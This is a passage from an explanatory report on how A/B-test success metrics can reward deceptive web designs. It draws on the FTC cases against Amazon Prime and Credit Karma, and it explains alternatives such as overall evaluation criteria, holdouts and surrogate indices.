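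Financial apps use similar designs, and an unsuitable investment can cost a user far more than an unwanted pair of shoes. Rijo (2026), in *58% of finfluencer posts give weak risk warnings, Finance Watch finds*, reports 107 dark patterns in bank and trading apps in four EU countries, including 40 cases of steering users towards an option the company preferred.

### Shaping a choice and deceiving the person who makes it

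Every page has to put its buttons somewhere and list its products in some order, and these decisions shape what people choose. Regulators call this online choice architecture. The British competition authority's *Online choice architecture discussion paper* divides it into the structure of the options, the information people receive and the pressure they are under. None of these is harmful in itself. The Department for Business and Trade's *Research into potentially harmful online choice architecture* examined default settings on 558 British shopping sites and apps. It concludes that a default can help or harm customers, depending on whether it matches what they want. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024), the study found defaults more helpful than harmful.

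Mathur and Acar offer a more precise way to sort designs. They ask whether a design makes one choice harder than another, influences people without their noticing, creates a false belief by statement or omission, hides or delays information people need, or restricts the choices available.

Only the question about false beliefs is strictly about deception. A countdown timer on a sale that really ends at midnight pressures shoppers without misleading them. If the timer restarts when the page reloads, it deceives them. The two timers can look identical and may well produce the same lift in a test.

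Mathur and Acar identified deceptive behaviour in 234 of their 1,818 cases, on 183 websites, which is less than 2% of the shops they visited. The true number is probably higher, because an outsider can see a timer restart but usually can't check a shop's stock levels. Even so, a rule that prohibited only false statements would miss much of the problem. StubHub showed its fees late but stated them correctly, and the mild design in the identity theft experiment relied mostly on making it harder to refuse.

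### The kinds of harm and what a conversion rate records

The losses to users fall into five broad kinds, and a conversion rate treats them differently.

| Harm | Example | Effect on the conversion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A fee appears only at checkout | Falls if people notice and leave, rises if they pay anyway |
| Time | Refusing an offer takes five screens | Falls if people abandon the page, rises if they give in |
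| Privacy | Refusing tracking takes more clicks than agreeing | Rises |
| Unwanted commitments | A free trial renews without clear notice | Rises |
| Distress | A message shames or frightens people into accepting | Falls if people leave in anger, rises if they comply |

A conversion rate can reflect harm only when the harm makes someone stop before converting. Privacy losses and unwanted commitments almost never do, because the conversion itself is the harmful event. The rate also doesn't measure the time people later spend trying to cancel.

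Surveys suggest that such losses are common, but don't measure how many are due to design rather than to other causes, such as buyers changing their minds. Citizens Advice's *Tricks of the trade* reports that 27% of British consumers have regretted an online purchase, 24% have spent more than they expected to and 26% felt they had spent too long looking for information.

A company's gain is also a poor measure of how much users lose. Suppose a visitor to StubHub would pay up to $105 for a seat listed at $100, and fees bring the total to $115. If the site shows the full price from the start, she does not buy. If it adds the fees only at checkout, she pays because she has already made up her mind. She loses $10, the difference between the total and what the seat was worth to her, while the site records a $115 sale it would not otherwise have made. If she were instead paying for an identity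 theft protection plan that she did not want or use, she would lose the entire fee every month until she noticed.

Hiding the fee did not drive customers away in either of two comparisons from the StubHub test, so StubHub had no commercial reason in its figures to go back to showing full prices. Buyers who had seen the fees late were 3.3% less likely than other buyers to stop using the site over the following year. Blake and colleagues advise caution about this result, because making a purchase also teaches people that the site is fast and reliable. Among customers who had logged in before the test began, whether or not they bought anything during it, the difference shrank to 0.65% and was not statistically significant.

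## What test records show at Amazon and Credit Karma

Companies seldom publish tests in which a confusing page beat a clear one. The fullest accounts come from law enforcement, because investigators can demand internal documents. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used such documents against Amazon and Credit Karma, a company that shows people their credit scores and recommends financial products. Both cases ended in settlements, so most of the evidence comes from the FTC's side, although much of it is in the companies' own words.

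### How people joined Prime by accident

Amazon Prime is a membership that offers faster delivery, video streaming and other benefits for $14.99 a month or $139 a year. Most new members start with a free trial that Amazon offers during checkout. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) describes a page that non-members had to get past before placing an order. In one version from 2018, a large orange button read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping", and a less noticeable blue link read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The price and the automatic renewal appeared only in small print at the bottom.

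Clicking the button started a Prime trial, even if the customer then abandoned the order, and the trial became a paid membership unless the customer cancelled. Amazon therefore counted a new member even when a shopper had clicked the orange button thinking it was the next step in checkout.

### Four attempts at a clearer page

The FTC alleges that Amazon experimented with clearer sign-up designs in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021, and that each time subscriptions fell and its leaders had the changes undone. The details in the complaint are less uniform than this summary.

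In 2018, Amazon researchers found that the button did not make clear that customers were joining Prime, and that some customers missed the link for declining. A team tested three changes on a small share of American customers:

- The button now read "Start your 30-day FREE trial" instead of "Get FREE two-day shipping".
- The link for declining now read "No Thanks" instead of "Continue without fast, free shipping".
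- The price and the automatic renewal now appeared outside the small print.

Sign-ups fell, and executives met on September 24 to discuss the problem. The main question was how many sign-ups Amazon was "willing to lose in order to prevent unintended" ones. The Prime organisation then ended the project.

In 2019, the designers who wanted the changes took the dispute to Russell Grandinetti, a senior vice-president. A memo for the meeting warned that "customers sign up without knowing they did" and that fixing this would reduce enrolment in the short term. Neil Lindsay, who ran Prime, raised the idea of making Prime as easy to decline as to join, which he called "scary". According to the FTC, Grandinetti vetoed any change that would reduce enrolment and told the Prime organisation to improve the pages as much as it could "while not hurting signups".

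That instruction is very hard to follow. Suppose 100 people join in an hour and ten of them did not mean to. A clearer page that stops eight of those ten will cut sign-ups by 8%, to 92, unless it also persuades eight other people to join. The better a page is at preventing accidental sign-ups, the more likely it is to violate the instruction. Amazon was in effect using sign-ups as a guardrail metric, so it was protecting a number that accidental sign-ups had inflated.

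The 2020 attempt went furthest. A memo from inside the Prime organisation argued that Amazon had built up "a significant clarity debt". One reason was that its experiments compared each new page with the existing, confusing one and mainly measured sign-ups and paid members, so clearer pages appeared to perform worse. Lindsay supported the proposal at first. In September, Amazon replaced the link for declining with a "No thanks" button, showed the price outside the terms and conditions, and put "Prime" or "Free Trial" on the sign-up button.

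Subscriptions fell again, and by November Prime was on course to miss its financial goals. In December, Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, the vice-president in charge of Prime, decided to restore the earlier design permanently. The next month, Ghani wrote to Lindsay that the September changes were close to the "minimum bar" for what they wanted to improve, but still had "a significant negative impact".

In 2021, a draft memo advised against clearer sign-up pages because of the "shock to business performance". The FTC demanded information from Amazon about Prime that March, and in May Amazon decided to change both its sign-up and its cancellation pages. The FTC attributes that decision to pressure from European regulators and the FTC itself. The complaint therefore gives good evidence of two reversals, in 2018 and 2020, while it describes the 2019 decision as a veto and the 2021 decision as one to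 make changes.

The ruling, the reports of the trial and the public version of the complaint all omit how far sign-ups fell, so nobody outside the case can compare the fall with the 21% rise in spending at StubHub. Prime's fees bring in $25 billion a year, so losing even 1% of that income would cost about $250 million.

Fewer accidental sign-ups probably explain part of the fall. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025) cites evidence that Lindsay knew that changes to the sign-up button had reduced the number of people enrolled without consent. But the fall may also include people who would have joined deliberately. Some who read the page carefully may have found a 30-day trial less attractive than free shipping, and a visible price may have put off others who would have been happy with Prime.

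### Two teams with opposed targets

Amazon judged the Prime organisation by its number of subscribers. It judged the separate Shopping Design organisation partly by how many customer "frustrations" it eliminated, including accidental sign-ups. A clearer page that reduced accidental sign-ups therefore helped the designers meet their goal but lowered the subscriber count. The designers could study the sign-up pages but had no authority to change them.

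According to a 2020 memo on Prime's plans for the following year, projects that made the terms clearer would bring membership down to "intentional and genuine members". That made them "a bad guy" to the membership total, so they fell below the cut-off when the organisation ranked its work. A manager with a membership target and more projects than staff can handle will tend to rank the ones that reduce membership last.

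The opposed targets are only part of the explanation. The FTC describes Grandinetti as having authority over both groups, and he settled the dispute in favour of sign-ups, although Amazon's side produced evidence that Prime did not report directly to him until 2021. The 2020 push for clarity came from inside the Prime organisation, and it still failed. The deeper cause seems to have been that Amazon's leaders cared more about the number of members than about how many had meant to join. Setting one group a different target did at least give some employees a reason to document the problem and keep raising it.

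The FTC alleges that Lindsay defended the existing design by saying that people who became members unknowingly would see how good Prime was and stay, so Amazon was "okay" with it. Some of them probably did, but customers who do not know they are members are unlikely to use most of the benefits.

The FTC alleges that Amazon used a similar measure for its cancellation process, judging success by the number of cancellations it prevented. Amazon called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. An internal group found that some members left the process too early because they wrongly thought they had finished cancelling. Amazon would have counted those people as successes on this measure. The District Court refers to evidence that many people who started to cancel but did not finish used no Prime benefits for the next 90 days.

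### What the judge decided and what Amazon answered

The case was based largely on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 law that covers subscriptions that renew unless the customer cancels. On September 17, 2025, shortly before the trial, Judge John Chun decided the questions he thought a reasonable jury could answer only one way.

| Question | FTC's case | Amazon's answer | Ruling |
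|---|---|---|---|
| Did customers see the terms before giving their billing details? | Amazon took the details first | It showed the terms before getting consent to use the details | Amazon broke the law |
| Were the terms clear and easy to notice? | The pages stressed "FREE" and "no commitments" | The designs were common, and customers understood them | Left to the jury |
| Did customers give informed consent? | Some saw no other way to complete their order | The buttons and nearby text explained the choice | Left to the jury |
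| Was cancelling simple? | Members had to confirm their decision three times | Customers could complete the process, or cancel by phone, email or chat | Left to the jury |

The judge found that Amazon had committed a violation by taking billing details before showing its terms. He did not decide whether the pages had tricked anyone. He also ruled that Lindsay and Ghani would be personally liable for violations by Amazon, partly because they had received repeated reports of customers' problems. He left Grandinetti's liability to the jury.

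Amazon argued that the law was too vague to follow. A commentator in the ABA Journal thought the lack of precedent and guidance gave the company a solid argument that it had not knowingly broken the law. Judge Chun rejected the vagueness argument, partly because Amazon (2023) had called the law a "clear statute" in an earlier motion.

Transport Topics' *Amazon Jury Trial Over FTC’s Prime Cancellation Claims Opens* reports that Amazon's lawyer, Moez Kaba, said in opening arguments that the FTC was objecting to formatting, such as fonts and button sizes, and had "cherry-picked" internal documents. He said that nobody became a member automatically and that unintended sign-ups affected a small portion of customers. Amazon also said that people joined for Prime's benefits and that it behaved like other subscription services, according to OPB's *Did Amazon trick people into paying for Prime?* (2025).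 Fortune (2025) quotes its argument that a small percentage of confused customers does not prove a violation.

This defence has some merit. Any page that millions of people use will confuse some of them, and Prime is popular with people who know they have it. But a small portion of Amazon's customers can still be a very large number of people. The law firm Katten's *FTC’s Landmark $2.5 Billion Amazon Settlement* (2025) reports that the FTC's lawyer told jurors Amazon had itself estimated more than 35 million "nonconsensual" enrolments over seven years. The FTC later used 35 million as its estimate for a wider group, which included people who had trouble cancelling, so the figure is not a precise count of accidental members.

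Kaba also said that cancelling took about 40 seconds before Amazon simplified the process in 2023, and 21 to 24 seconds afterwards. These averages presumably cover only people who finished, so they would not show how many gave up.

The two sides settled on September 25, two days after the opening arguments. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Under the settlement, Amazon must offer a clear button for declining Prime, disclose the price and renewal terms during sign-up, and let people cancel easily by the method they used to join. The September 2020 design already had a button for declining and a more visible price.

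The refunds come to about $43 each when divided among 35 million people, or a little over three months' fees at the older price of $12.99. Lake reports in *Amazon is cutting checks to millions of customers* that a revised order later raised the maximum refund from $51 to $200 and made the remaining payments automatic. The FTC (2026) announced additional payments in September 2026. The full $2.5 billion is about a tenth of Prime's annual fee revenue.

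### "Pre-approved" offers at Credit Karma

Tests at Amazon made a confusing design expensive to remove, while tests at Credit Karma showed that a misleading phrase attracted more clicks. The FTC alleges that from February 2018 to April 2021 Credit Karma falsely told many users that they were "pre-approved" for credit cards and other offers. Its complaint (FTC, 2022) describes A/B tests that compared this phrase with a claim that users had "excellent" odds of approval. More people clicked on "pre-approved", but the public version of the complaint omits how many more.

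According to the FTC, lenders turned down almost a third of applicants for many of these offers. Some applicants had short credit histories or past bankruptcies. Each application led to a "hard inquiry", a check on the person's credit record that can lower their credit score.

Changing the phrase did not change anyone's chance of getting a card. If it brought in 100 extra applicants and lenders refused them at the same rate as the others, about 30 people would have wasted their time and perhaps damaged their credit. All 100 would count as gains in the click rate. The number of approved applications would be a better measure, but it would still leave out the harm to the 30.

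The "excellent" wording may not have been accurate either, since odds of about two in three are not excellent. The FTC also objected to a separate claim that users had "90% odds". A test can only rank the wordings it includes, so if both are exaggerated, the winner will be too.

The FTC cites an internal document in which Credit Karma attributed the extra clicks on "pre-approved" to the "certainty" of the phrase. In its guidance for businesses, the FTC presents the choice of "pre-approved" over the alternatives as a sign that the company knew what it was doing.

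Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million to compensate people who had wasted time on applications, to stop making such claims and to keep records of its tests. The FTC voted 4–0 to make the order final. No court examined the allegations. A news report on the website Deceptive Patterns points out that the agency did not announce how many people the offers had affected. This makes it hard to judge whether $3 million was a large sum for the harm.

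### Warning signs inside the companies

Amazon and Credit Karma both had evidence of a problem well before the FTC acted. When Amazon asked people why they were cancelling Prime, one reason they gave was "I did not mean to sign up for Amazon Prime". The public complaint omits the share who gave this answer between November 2018 and February 2019. A survey of people who cancel also misses anyone who has not yet noticed the charge.

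Amazon studied customer service calls from people who said they had joined by accident, and grouped the callers by how long ago they had enrolled. According to the FTC, the groups ranged from people who had paid once to people who had paid twelve times. At one charge a month, someone in the last group had been a member for about a year.

Credit Karma's training materials told its support staff to expect the question "I was declined for a pre-approved credit card offer .... How is that possible?!?!?!" Companies usually prepare answers to complaints they expect to hear often. A reviewer can see the conflict without statistics by comparing such answers with the promises on the page.

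Amazon could also look for people who paid for Prime without using it. An internal memo said that customers who joined unknowingly could "go through multiple billing cycles without using benefits". In September 2020 the company used five factors to estimate how many subscribers did not know they were members. The FTC alleges that Amazon knew who nearly all the accidental members were but refunded only those who noticed the charges and complained.

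Employees repeatedly raised concerns. One wrote to Ghani in July 2020 that an unknown $12.99 charge "could mean grocery money for a family". Another objected that colleagues congratulated one another for changing the colour of a headline while "not even telling customers what they are signing up for". When a programme manager raised the subject in a group email, a vice-president replied that email was not the place to discuss it. At the trial, the FTC's lawyer said Ghani had responded to the message about grocery money by consulting a lawyer and saying he would coach its author on what to write in emails.

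The worried emails from Amazon employees deserve weight because the surveys, the support calls and the company's own tests pointed to the same problem. A few such emails would prove little on their own, since a company of Amazon's size will have employees who object to almost any decision.

### Companies that nobody investigated

Two cases cannot show how common this behaviour is. The FTC looks for signs of serious harm when it chooses companies, so its cases are probably worse than average.

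Some similar cases may never be discovered, however. The FTC alleges that a year after its first demand, Amazon had handed over fewer than 9,000 documents, and that the agency learned of important material only when Business Insider published leaked information in March 2022. It would be harder to build a case against a company with no leaks, or one that had never tested a clearer page.

In its defence, Amazon presented evidence that its cancellation process resembled those of other digital subscriptions. If so, other companies' customers may well have had the same trouble, but the comparison does not show how many of them were paying by mistake.

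The cases also do not establish whether testing produced the designs. The FTC says that Amazon regularly tested its sign-up pages, but does not explain in its public complaint whether Amazon chose the orange button because it won a test or because somebody liked it. The Amazon case is therefore better evidence that testing can keep a confusing page in place than that testing creates one. Credit Karma did test its phrase against an alternative, but it might have used "pre-approved" even without the test.

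Some companies may also have tried a clearer page, lost some sign-ups and kept the page anyway. The FTC would have had little reason to investigate them, and their test results would probably have stayed private.

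## Choosing a success measure that counts what happens after the conversion

Amazon's clearer sign-up pages looked like failures partly because the company counted everyone who joined, including people who had not meant to. A team can avoid this by counting only people who meant to subscribe.

In the subscription test with 70,000 visitors per version, page A brought in 2,800 sign-ups and page B 3,010. Suppose that 140 of A's sign-ups and 350 of B's were unintended. Each page then has 2,660 intended subscribers, or 3.8% of its visitors, and B's lead of 210 comes entirely from unintended sign-ups.

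The tie is only approximate, because chance affects this count too. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in intended subscribers runs from about 140 fewer for B to about 140 more. B may be slightly better or worse than A for people who want the product, but the test provides no evidence that B helped them.

### Estimating the number of unintended sign-ups

The most direct way to find out what people meant to do is to ask them, because a website's logs do not record it. A few days after sign-up, the company could email a random 400 new subscribers from each version and ask what they signed up for and what it will cost. If 20 of A's subscribers and 47 of B's do not know that they have a paid plan that renews, scaling up to all new subscribers gives 140 unintended sign-ups for A and about 350 for B. The survey is precise enough to show that B has more, but the true difference could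 be from about 110 to 320.

Some people will not answer the survey, and those who do not know they have a subscription seem especially likely to ignore an email about it, so the survey will tend to miss some unintended sign-ups. It also alerts people to the coming charge, which is good for them but means the company should leave them out of later counts of refunds and usage.

People who subscribed by accident should ask for refunds more often and use the product less than other subscribers. *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) describes a European newspaper that offered short trials. Of 85 readers whose trial had automatically become a paid subscription, half did not visit the site in the next two weeks, compared with 9% of 75 readers who had actively chosen to renew.

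The table shows what the company might see if it could follow every subscriber. The rates are illustrative, though the non-use rates are close to the newspaper's.

| Sign of a problem | Rate among unintended sign-ups | Rate among intended subscribers | Number on page A | Number on page B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a refund within 60 days | 40% | 1% | 83 | 167 |
| Does not use the product in the first paid month | 50% | 10% | 336 | 441 |

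In practice the team would see only the last two columns and would have to work backwards. If N people signed up and R of them asked for a refund, the number of unintended sign-ups U is:

U = (R − r_i × N) / (r_u − r_i)

Here r_u and r_i are the refund rates among unintended and intended subscribers. The company could estimate both by surveying people who joined some months ago. For page B, U is (167 − 0.01 × 3,010) / 0.39, or about 350. The same formula works with rates of non-use in place of refund rates.

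The formula's weak assumption is that r_u is the same on both pages. Suppose B hides the renewal so well that only 20% of its unintended subscribers notice the charge and ask for a refund. B would then have about 97 refund requests, and the formula would give 170 unintended sign-ups instead of 350. A low refund rate can mean that customers are happy or that they have not looked at their bank statements. Non-use helps to distinguish the two, because people are unlikely to use a subscription they do not know they have.

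With a 30-day free trial, these counts come too late for a two-week test. The team can make a provisional decision from the survey and keep following the two groups until after the first or second charge. Because the software assigned visitors to the pages at random, the comparison remains fair after the test ends.

### Building the overall evaluation criterion

A company usually cares about several results, and a variant may improve one while worsening another. The overall evaluation criterion (OEC) sets in advance how much of one result the company would give up for a given gain in another. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), the textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, says that an OEC's measures should be sensitive enough to show real changes during the test, and that a good OEC often takes several attempts.

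*Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) argues that even profit is a poor success measure over two weeks, because a company can increase it by raising prices and lose customers later. It recommends considering what drives a customer's lifetime value. It also suggests computing hundreds of other metrics to learn from, but basing the decision on the overall evaluation criterion (OEC).

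For the subscription page, a simple version is:

OEC = (v × I − c × U) / n

I is the number of intended subscribers, U is the number of unintended ones, and n is the number of visitors. The weight v is the value of an intended subscriber, and the weight c is the cost of an unintended one. Suppose the plan costs $10 a month, intended subscribers stay for ten months, and unintended ones pay for three months before they notice and cancel. The company might set v at $100, the revenue from each intended subscriber, and c at $30, the money each unintended subscriber loses.

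Page A then scores $3.74 per visitor and page B $3.65. If the company had used revenue instead, it would have added the $30 rather than subtracting it. A would have scored $3.86 and B $3.95, so B would have won.

Data cannot settle whether the $30 should count as a gain or a loss. Someone has to decide, preferably before seeing the results, that money from people who did not agree to pay is not a success. The size of c also matters. With these weights, B would beat A if it brought in more than 63 extra intended subscribers, despite also bringing in 210 extra unintended ones. A company that finds this trade unacceptable also needs a guardrail metric.

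### Amazon's emails and Bing's bug

Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe how Amazon corrected a measure of this kind. Amazon had automated email campaigns that, for example, told customers about a new book by an author they had bought before. It originally judged each campaign by the revenue from people who clicked through. Since an extra email could hardly reduce that revenue, the measure favoured sending more and more of them, and customers complained. Amazon first limited how often it could email each person, and then changed the measure to include the cost of driving people off the mailing list:

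OEC = (revenue from recipients − s × L) / n

Here s is the number of people who unsubscribe, L is the lifetime revenue Amazon expects to lose when it can no longer email a customer, and n is the number of users in the variant. For example, if L is $3, a campaign that earns $1,500 but causes 600 people to unsubscribe loses $300 overall. When Amazon set L at just a few dollars, more than half of its campaigns had a negative score.

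The new measure also gave Amazon a reason to redesign its unsubscribe page. By default, the page now unsubscribed people only from the type of campaign they had received, instead of from all Amazon emails. This probably suited customers who were tired of one kind of message, but someone who wanted no more emails could easily have missed the difference. Because L measured Amazon's loss rather than customers' annoyance, Amazon could improve its score by keeping more annoyed people on the list as well as by annoying fewer people.

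The 2012 paper *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, by Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, reports that a bug in a Bing experiment showed people very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's leaders wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the bug counted as a success by their goals even though it made the search results worse.

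To find a better measure, the team split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The number of users can't be used to judge a test, because the experiment's design fixes how many people see each version. Queries per session are ambiguous, since more of them may mean that people are struggling to find an answer and fewer may mean that they have given up. Sessions per user are the most useful of the three measures, because satisfied people tend to come back, and Bing made them a key part of its overall evaluation criterion (OEC).

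A later experiment supports using sessions per user as the success measure. According to Sigerson and colleagues, Bing deliberately made its search results worse and found that people worked harder on each search but gradually returned less often. However, sessions per user is hard to measure precisely. Kohavi and Longbotham note that running a test for longer makes click-through rates more sensitive to changes but does not do the same for sessions per user, so a team may need many more users to detect a change.

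Bing's OEC still includes revenue, but weighs it against sessions per user and other measures of user experience, as *Introduction and Motivation* explains. When Bing tested adverts with extra links to parts of the advertiser's site, revenue rose but the user measures got worse, probably because the adverts took up more space. With only a revenue target, the team would have stopped there. Instead, it kept the links and showed fewer adverts per search. Kohavi and Longbotham report that this version earned tens of millions of dollars more a year, with no overall effect on users.

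### How Google measured learned ad blindness

Some effects take months to develop because people have to learn from experience. Someone who keeps clicking on poor adverts may stop looking at adverts altogether. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) calls this ads blindness, and calls the opposite, a growing willingness to click, ads sightedness.

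Running an ordinary test for longer does not measure this learning well. If a page with more adverts gets 5% more clicks in week one and 3% more in week twelve, users may have learned to ignore adverts, but the season may also have changed, or Google may have updated another part of the system. These influences are often larger than the learning, and Google found it practically impossible to correct for them with statistics.

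Google's solution was to give both groups the same page after the test. For several months, one group sees the old adverts and the other sees the new ones. Once both groups see the same page, the team compares how often they click. Any difference must then come from what people experienced before. The team also compares the groups before the test to check that they were alike.

This gives no result until the test is over, so Google added a way to measure the learning during the test. It recognises browsers by their cookies, which are small identifying files. One group of cookies gets the new adverts every day. Each day, Google also picks a fresh group at random from a large pool that normally gets the old adverts, and shows it the new ones for that day only. Both groups see the same page that day, but only the first group has had weeks of experience with it.

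*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that, across ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. The main influence was the quality of the adverts users had already seen or clicked, including the pages those adverts led to. Google built this effect into a long-term overall evaluation criterion (OEC). It changed its advert auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click, and it cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business.

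The method has limits for judging dark patterns, because most of them are changes to the user interface. The models that predicted long-term effects did not cover such changes, which the team found much harder to model. Each study also took about three months, so even Google had few results to learn from.

### What auto-renewal did at a newspaper

The newspaper study by Miller and colleagues is rare in tracking subscriptions for nearly two years. Between May and August 2018, about 1.4 million readers who reached the newspaper's paywall saw one of several trial offers. The trials lasted two or four weeks and cost either nothing or €0.99. Some renewed automatically unless the reader cancelled, and others ended unless the reader chose to continue. After the trial, a subscription cost €19.99 a month for two months and €34.99 after that. The analysis left out one of the eight groups because a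 technical error let its members sign up without giving payment details.

Miller and colleagues counted every kind of subscription that readers took out, including ones that were not part of the experiment.

| Outcome | Auto-renewal compared with automatic cancellation |
|---|---|
| People who subscribed during the trial period | 35% fewer |
| Share of days subscribed, in the first months after the trial | 20–38% higher |
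| Share of days subscribed, after about a year | Lower |
| People who subscribed at any point | 23% fewer |
| Total revenue per reader after the trial | Higher, but not significantly so from month 16 |

A team that measured sign-ups during the trial would have rejected auto-renewal. One that measured paid subscriptions a few months later would have adopted it, and one that measured subscriber numbers after 20 months would have rejected it.

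Auto-renewal looks good in the first months after the trial because many people who no longer wanted the subscription had not yet cancelled it. Miller and colleagues estimate that these people had an 85% chance each month of failing to cancel. At that rate, about half would still be paying after four months and 14% after a year. To cancel, subscribers had to phone, write to the newspaper or use a contact page.

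In the structural model, 46% of readers were liable to put off cancelling, and all but about one in twelve of them seem to have foreseen it. Those who foresaw it often declined the offer, which reduced take-up about as much as raising the price of the trial by €4 would have. Some readers with a strong interest in the newspaper were still less likely to subscribe long after the trial ended, which Miller and colleagues interpret as lasting resentment of the offer.

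This makes a popular measure, the share of trial users who go on to pay, badly misleading. With auto-renewal, the share who paid for at least a month was 1,200% higher. That figure leaves out everyone the offer put off, as well as people who let the trial lapse and later bought a different subscription. A team should therefore count results per visitor, as in the OEC above, not per person who signed up.

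Readers could protect themselves because the terms were clear. When Miller and colleagues showed the offers to 101 people outside the experiment, 98 correctly identified whether each one renewed automatically. If the newspaper had hidden the renewal, fewer readers would have known to decline, and the 35% fall in sign-ups might have been much smaller. The experiment is good evidence about clearly disclosed auto-renewal, but it probably understates how many people would sign up if the renewal were hidden.

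### Holdouts

The newspaper could follow its original groups because most people decide only once or twice whether to subscribe. People who use a product every day keep encountering the new design, so a company that wants to know the design's later effects has to keep a group of users, called a holdout, on the old one.

A holdout can also measure many changes together. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook runs thousands of tests a day and keeps a group of users who get none of the changes. Comparing them with everyone else shows the combined effect over a long period. This could reveal the kind of gradual loss that 20 small changes to a renewal notice can cause, if the company measures whether people notice the renewal.

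A holdout doesn't have to be large. If the subscription site gets 140,000 visitors every two weeks and keeps 5% of them on page A, about 91,000 people will see A in six months, which is more than saw it in the original test.

Holdouts can considerably change a company's view of a design. Sigerson and colleagues describe a notification badge at Pinterest that raised daily users by 7% at first but by 2.5% later. At Facebook, sending only the most relevant notifications reduced time spent on the site at first but had increased it after a year.

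But maintaining old versions takes a lot of work, and a holdout that covers many changes cannot show which of them caused the harm. Companies also tend to stop tests early when the results are obviously bad, so the experiments that run for a long time are an unrepresentative sample. Most users get the new design while the company waits for the result. If a team already suspects that a page misleads people, it should not keep 95% of visitors on it for six months to find out.

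### Predicting the long-term result

A surrogate index is meant to avoid the wait for a long-term result by predicting it from early behaviour. A company takes past users whose later behaviour it knows and fits a model that predicts, say, a year's revenue from what people did in their first two weeks. It then applies the model to everyone in a new test and compares the average predictions for the two versions. The index is E[Y | S, X], the expected long-term outcome Y given early behaviour S and what the company knew about the user beforehand, X.

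*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) gives three conditions for this to work. People must be comparable across versions, which random assignment ensures. Among people with the same S and X, knowing which version someone saw must not help predict the long-term outcome (the surrogacy assumption). The relationship between early and later behaviour must be the same in the past data as in the new test (the comparability assumption).

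A misleading page violates surrogacy, because two people who both signed up are not equally likely to stay if only one saw the renewal terms. Suppose the company's past data come from page A, where the average sign-up brought in $96.50. An index based only on sign-ups would predict that B's 3,010 sign-ups will bring in 7.5% more revenue than A's. With the figures used for the OEC, the true increase is 2.3%, because more of B's subscribers leave after three months. Adding early signs of intent to the index, such as whether someone used the product in the first week, would reduce the error.

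Sigerson and colleagues report that practitioners are wary of elaborate indices. Past data can mislead because two things may be correlated without one causing the other. For instance, people with more free time may be more active both now and later. In a 21-month experiment with adverts on the music service Pandora, methods based on such data sometimes got even the direction of the long-term effect wrong. Many practitioners prefer the simplest predictor, the short-term value of the metric they care about in the long term. It is often hard to beat, but it works poorly for rare purchases, for very new products and when revenue and engagement move in opposite directions.

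They also warn that a team could game an early measure. If people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60, a team might send everyone a notification on day seven. Activity that day would rise, but it would no longer predict much about day 60. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) explains that surrogacy and comparability both require the link between early and later results to stay the same.

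Several recent methods use past experiments to check whether a proxy metric leads to good decisions:

- *PROXIMA* scores a proxy on whether its effects correlate with long-term effects across past tests, whether it would have led to the same decisions, and whether both hold for different groups of users.
- *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), from Netflix, compares whole rules for choosing variants. The idea is to judge a rule on data that played no part in the choice, so that a lucky result does not count twice.
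- *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) concerns how to combine quick proxies with the long-term metric itself. Sigerson and colleagues cite it for the finding that the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. A large test can use a measure that is closer to the real goal but harder to move.

Meta has also used its past experiments to build a model that predicts long-term changes from short-term ones. All of these methods require data from long experiments, and few companies have run enough of them. A smaller company could still run two or three long tests and check whether its usual measure would have led it to choose the right version.

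Predicting the long-term goal more accurately does not help if that goal is revenue. *PROXIMA* would give a high score to a proxy that reliably predicts payments from people who do not know they are subscribed.

### Whether long-term profit protects users

People often argue that companies need only consider long-term results, because mistreating customers eventually hurts the business. Google's experience with adverts, Bing's bug and Facebook's notifications all support this argument. In each case, people used the product often, could tell when it got worse and could easily use it less.

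People do not always respond so strongly. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave 1,810 Facebook users a browser extension that hid 82% of the adverts for some of them. Their time on Facebook rose by only 6%. Perhaps the adverts bothered people very little, or perhaps people disliked them but had nowhere else to find their friends. The small rise fits both explanations, so a company that measured satisfaction by time spent could miss a real annoyance.

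The argument for measuring over a longer period is weakest for people who never notice the harm, because their continued payments make the misleading page look better. In the subscription example, page B brings in 210 extra people who did not mean to subscribe. If they all notice the first charge and get a refund, and each refund costs the company $10 in staff time, B loses $2,100. If they notice after three payments and do not ask for the money back, B earns an extra $6,300. If they pay for two years, it earns an extra $50,400.

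PYMNTS's *Consumer ‘Inertia’ Boosts Subscription Firms’ Revenues by 200%* reports an estimate by Stanford economists that customers' inattention raises some subscription companies' revenue by 14% to 200%. Customers often reconsider a subscription only when they have to enter new bank card details. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025) suggests that inattention may also explain why free trials are so long. A few days are probably enough to judge a music service, but a 30-day or 60-day trial gives customers more time to forget about it.

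Lost reputation could still make page B unprofitable. At $100 each, losing 63 intended subscribers, only 2.4% of the number B brought in, would cancel out the $6,300. But an A/B test is a poor way to detect this loss. If angry customers complain online, people who were going to see page A will also read the complaints. Sign-ups may then fall equally on both pages, and the test will show no difference.

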